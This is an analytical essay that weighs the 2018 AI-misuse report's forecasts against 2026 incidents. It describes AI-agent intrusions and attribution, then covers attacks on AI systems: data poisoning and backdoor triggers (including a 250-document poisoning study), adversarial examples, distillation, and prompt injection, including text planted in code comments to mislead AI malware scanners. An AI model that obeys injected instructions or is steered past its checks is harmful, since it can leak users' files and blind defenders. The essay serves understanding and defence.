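In its advisory *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the Swiss NCSC tells organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Researchers needed roughly that long to write the PaperCut exploits, so even organisations that follow the advice have little margin. Many can't follow it, because they have few technical staff or depend on old systems that no longer receive patches.

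The 2018 report's concern about technologically conservative companies, poorer states, small businesses and individuals was justified. It expected governments and major corporations to adopt new defences early, and suggested that these other groups would need protection built into common products or available at low prices. The Swiss victims did include small and medium-sized companies, but they also included infrastructure operators, and attackers reportedly used an AI tool called ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October 2026. Even organisations with a lot to lose have failed to patch in time.

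Most of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were ordinary. The agents in Britain used leaked credentials, missing logins and badly configured systems, and the UK NCSC said that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The head of the Swiss agency likewise said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). This is true but only mildly reassuring. Many organisations got away with such flaws for years because nobody had time to look for them, and agents have removed that protection.

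The 2018 report also presented centralised defence as promising, with Gmail's spam filtering as the model. One provider can learn from attacks on millions of users and protect them all, although a successful attack on the provider then does more damage. Britain is planning a similar system called Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks, and has allocated £60 million to its first phase. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. The agency's annual report gives a more optimistic long-term outlook, because defenders control the systems under attack and can change them.

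Brundage and colleagues also proposed restricting access, for instance by letting customers use an AI system through a central provider without receiving a copy. They doubted that limits would fully work, because determined attackers could steal the code. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it gave its cybersecurity-focused model, Claude Mythos, only a limited release. Google shuts down accounts that misuse Gemini.

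Such limits can give defenders more time, but attackers have alternatives. The UK NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks, used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. Withdrawing a framework may also have little effect. CyberStrikeAI's owner, ThreatBook, withdrew the tool in November because criminals were abusing it, but the attacker in Microsoft's case switched to a modified copy of ARTEX in about the same month.

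### Attribution

The 2018 report predicted that automation would make attackers more anonymous, and so make attacks harder to attribute. Several of the 2026 cases seem to fit this prediction. Nobody knows who attacked the Swiss organisations. Google named no group or state behind exploit_agent, and identified its users as Russian speakers only from comments in the code. This is weak evidence, because anyone can have a model write comments in Russian, and the person running a tool may not be its author.

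Shared tools probably make it even harder to identify attackers, because investigators often recognise a group by its own malware and habits, and those clues disappear when everyone uses the same software. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. Code written by a language model may also hide the programmer's style.

On the other hand, today's agents are noisy. They try so many things so quickly that defenders can often spot them, even though each action may look like normal traffic, as the Italian team found. But noise mostly helps defenders detect an attack, not find out who launched it. The operator of exploit_agent left the whole system on an exposed server along with the stolen data, and Google still couldn't name anyone. The UK NCSC also warns that later frameworks may be quieter.

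The best evidence against the forecast comes from AI companies. When an attacker uses a commercial model, the provider gets a record of the planning, which investigators of an ordinary intrusion rarely have. Google connected work done with Gemini to APT27, a group it links to China, and saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of prompts to study known flaws and check exploits. Anthropic also accused a particular state in its 2025 espionage case. Providers don't get this record when attackers run models on their own machines, as exploit_agent partly did. Google also doesn't believe that the criminals behind the May zero-day used Gemini.

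AI has therefore probably made attribution easier for some attacks that rely on commercial models, and harder for those that combine shared tools with local models. The forecast as a whole is the weakest of the report's claims about hacking, and it remains unproven because these cases don't show what share of attacks investigators could attribute before and after AI.

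## Attacks on AI systems

Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to target AI systems as well as use them. An ordinary vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow (where a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold), is a mistake in particular lines of code, and a programmer who finds it can correct it. A machine learning model's behaviour instead depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to fit examples. If the model produces the wrong output for an input, its developers can retrain it on that input, but they usually can't tell which other inputs would cause the same mistake. So a system that outperforms people at a task can still "fail in ways that a human never would".

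Such failures are worse when many copies of the same AI system are in use. Suppose a trick fools one security guard in a hundred. An attacker who tries it at 1,000 buildings will get into about ten. If the same AI model guards every building, the trick works either everywhere or nowhere, and an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment in private until something works. The report's worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons.

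Ordinary software has this problem too. One flaw in a popular operating system exposes every computer that runs it, but a patch can usually remove the flaw permanently. Copies of a language model are also less alike in practice than the argument implies. Companies give the same model different instructions and data, and its answers vary at random, so a trick that works on one product may fail on another.

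### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mentioned two possible aims, damaging the model and planting a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For instance, if an attacker labels enough training photographs of people in a certain pair of glasses as employees, a face recognition system may admit anyone who wears them.

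The attacker has to get the poisoned examples into the training data and past any filtering. To use a backdoor, the attacker also has to present the trigger later. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data. This had seemed likely, and it would have protected large models because they train on so much text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

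A hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and one person could easily put that many pages online.

The result is worrying, but a backdoor that only produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker. The experiment left open whether so few documents could teach a model to do something worse, such as writing insecure code, and whether the effect would hold in much larger models. An attacker also can't be sure that an AI company will collect the poisoned pages. But a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, so a lack of known victims would be weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

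### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model misinterpret it. The 2018 report gives the example of changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign. A person still recognizes the sign, but a self-driving car's software classifies it as something else.

Small changes to an image can have a large effect because a model combines many numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001. Changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that helps the attacker, moves the total by 1, which may be enough to change the model's answer.

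The attacker needs to know the weights or practise on a similar model to choose those directions. On a real road the attacker also can't edit the camera's pixels, and has to alter the sign in a way that works from many distances and angles. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did this by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained themselves mistook it for a speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames they filmed from a moving car, but they did not attack a commercial car. Such attacks on road signs seem to have happened only in research, perhaps because anyone who wants to cause a crash can remove the sign instead.

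Criminals have strong reason to fool security software. Brundage and colleagues warned that using machine learning for defence could itself "expand the attack surface" (the places where an attacker can try to get in), because few people had worked on making it robust against attackers who anticipated its use. Researchers had already crafted malicious PDF files that got past a machine learning detector.

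Real attackers now use a similar but cruder technique. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless code generated by a language model, apparently as camouflage. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. This is an adversarial example in a loose sense, since the attacker alters the input so that a detector will misjudge it. But padding can also mislead older scanners and human analysts, so it doesn't depend on a weakness specific to AI.

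### Model extraction and distillation

The title of the 2018 report's scenario on model extraction includes the word "capabilities", but the description covers only an attacker working out a remote model's parameters by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. For a very simple model, this takes only algebra. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying 20 facts about them by fixed weights and adding a constant. Anyone who can see the exact scores can find the 20 weights and the constant with 21 well-chosen applications.

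A large language model has billions of parameters that interact in complicated ways, and different sets of parameters can give the same outputs. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20, but this was far from recovering a whole model.

Copying a model's abilities is easier than obtaining its parameters. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them, which doesn't require knowing the first model's parameters. Distillation has legitimate uses, and Google offers it to customers, but distilling Google's Gemini models without permission violates the company's terms of service.

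In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts told the model to reason in the user's language, and their range suggested an attempt to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), by September some other campaigns involved more than 100 million prompts and covered images, sound and video as well as text.

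The distillation attempts that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February came from companies and researchers, and it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. It also said that distillation doesn't usually threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services, which is how the 2018 report defined digital security. Much of this activity is therefore closer to a commercial dispute than to the attacks in the rest of the digital chapter. Distillation matters more for security if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. It also weakens the 2018 proposal to let customers use powerful models only through a central provider, because customers can copy some of what a model does without ever receiving it.

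Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a successful hack could give the attacker a trained model, including its parameters, and this has since happened. In one case that Mitchell describes, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* also reports a Chinese state espionage campaign targeting AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

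### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence, from which the model generates its answer. If the page contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the user's request.

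Developers can label the different parts and train the model to ignore commands in the page, which makes the model less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Today's language models don't separate commands from data as strictly.

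The attack works only if the hidden text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the model has enough access to do damage. A chatbot that can only write text may mislead its user, while an AI agent with access to email might send private files to the attacker. Developers can reduce the danger by restricting what an agent may do or by requiring a person to approve risky actions, although both measures make the agent less useful.

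The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, but the attack fits fairly well into the 2018 report's general category of AI weaknesses that differ from ordinary software flaws. The report offered data poisoning and adversarial examples as instances of such weaknesses, not as a complete list. Its conclusion also warned that future systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, which would let a hacker give them dangerous new aims. This describes a hijacked agent fairly well. The category is not a perfect fit, because people also follow instructions from the wrong source, as they do in phishing attacks.

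Mitchell reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, put misleading text in the comments of its malicious code. Comments are notes for programmers, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. But a language model checking the code for malware reads them, and the group wanted the text to make the model fail or skip the malicious part. Google's account describes the attempt but not how often it worked. The attempt still supports the 2018 report's warning about defensive machine learning, because a scanner that ignored comments would not have had this weakness.

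### The software around the model

TeamPCP mostly used more conventional methods. In March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which lets a program connect to language models from different companies. The group planted code that stole passwords and access keys, and profited from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that because LiteLLM is so popular, the attack could expose many organisations' keys to AI services. This resembles the mass failure of identical AI systems that the 2018 report warned about, except that the victims shared an ordinary software package.

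Attackers have also targeted users of OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, reported that some of OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, contained hidden malicious code. OpenClaw's public marketplace now has VirusTotal scan every skill before approving it. However, VirusTotal's scanner uses a language model, so attackers may try to fool it with hidden text, as TeamPCP did.

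In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that frontier models remained "highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers were targeting the software connected to them. Google has an interest in saying this because it sells such models, but the claim fits these cases. An attacker using prompt injection doesn't have to compromise the model directly, only to put text where the model will read it.

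Other criminals want to use AI without paying for it. Mitchell reports that demand for stolen credentials for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply, and that average prices on criminal marketplaces more than doubled in 2026. In one intrusion, the attackers used a leaked access token to enter a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more computing power.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' bills for fraudulent use in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. One group ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, and specialised middlemen now pool and resell stolen access. Stolen accounts also make attacks harder to attribute, because the AI provider's records show the victim's account.

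### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI accuses North Korea of largest-ever cryptocurrency hack against Binance*. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance traced the theft to a months-long intrusion and said that a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and its own internal AI tools had helped the attackers reach engineers' devices.

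In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that on 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. He argued that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which required an AI model.

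It's unclear from Segal's description whether the attackers exploited a weakness of AI. They may have hidden instructions in something the tool read, which would be prompt injection. But if they used the access of an engineer whose computer they already controlled, the tool may have worked as designed. The problem would then be excessive permissions, and an ordinary administration program with the same permissions could have been just as useful to the attackers.

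The AI tool may still have mattered a great deal. The attackers compromised two engineers' computers with the fake interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then drained the funds through a third engineer's computer. If the tool led them to that third computer, this attack depended on it, though they might have found another way in.

### Do attacks increasingly exploit AI systems?

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecast that attacks would increasingly exploit AI systems, because these systems had unresolved vulnerabilities and would become more widespread. Both premises have held up. If any attack on an AI product, model or account counts, the forecast has clearly come true. Attackers now sell stolen chatbot access, which had little market in 2018, and plant malicious add-ons in AI agents of a kind that did not exist then.

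Brundage and colleagues predicted specifically that attackers would exploit the vulnerabilities of AI systems. Most of the incidents in 2026 relied on stolen keys, tampered packages and excessive permissions, which are just as useful against other software. The clearest exceptions are TeamPCP's text for AI scanners and the configuration files it used to get AI coding assistants to run its scripts. Brundage and colleagues assumed that attackers would use AI's weaknesses simply because they existed, but attackers usually take the easiest way in, which is still often a leaked password.

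On this narrower reading, the forecast is right about the direction of change but not yet about the typical attack. Prompt injection is most likely to confirm it more fully, because companies are giving AI agents more access while having them read more material from strangers. Successful attacks may be hard to recognise, since the victim's records could show only an authorised assistant carrying out an instruction.
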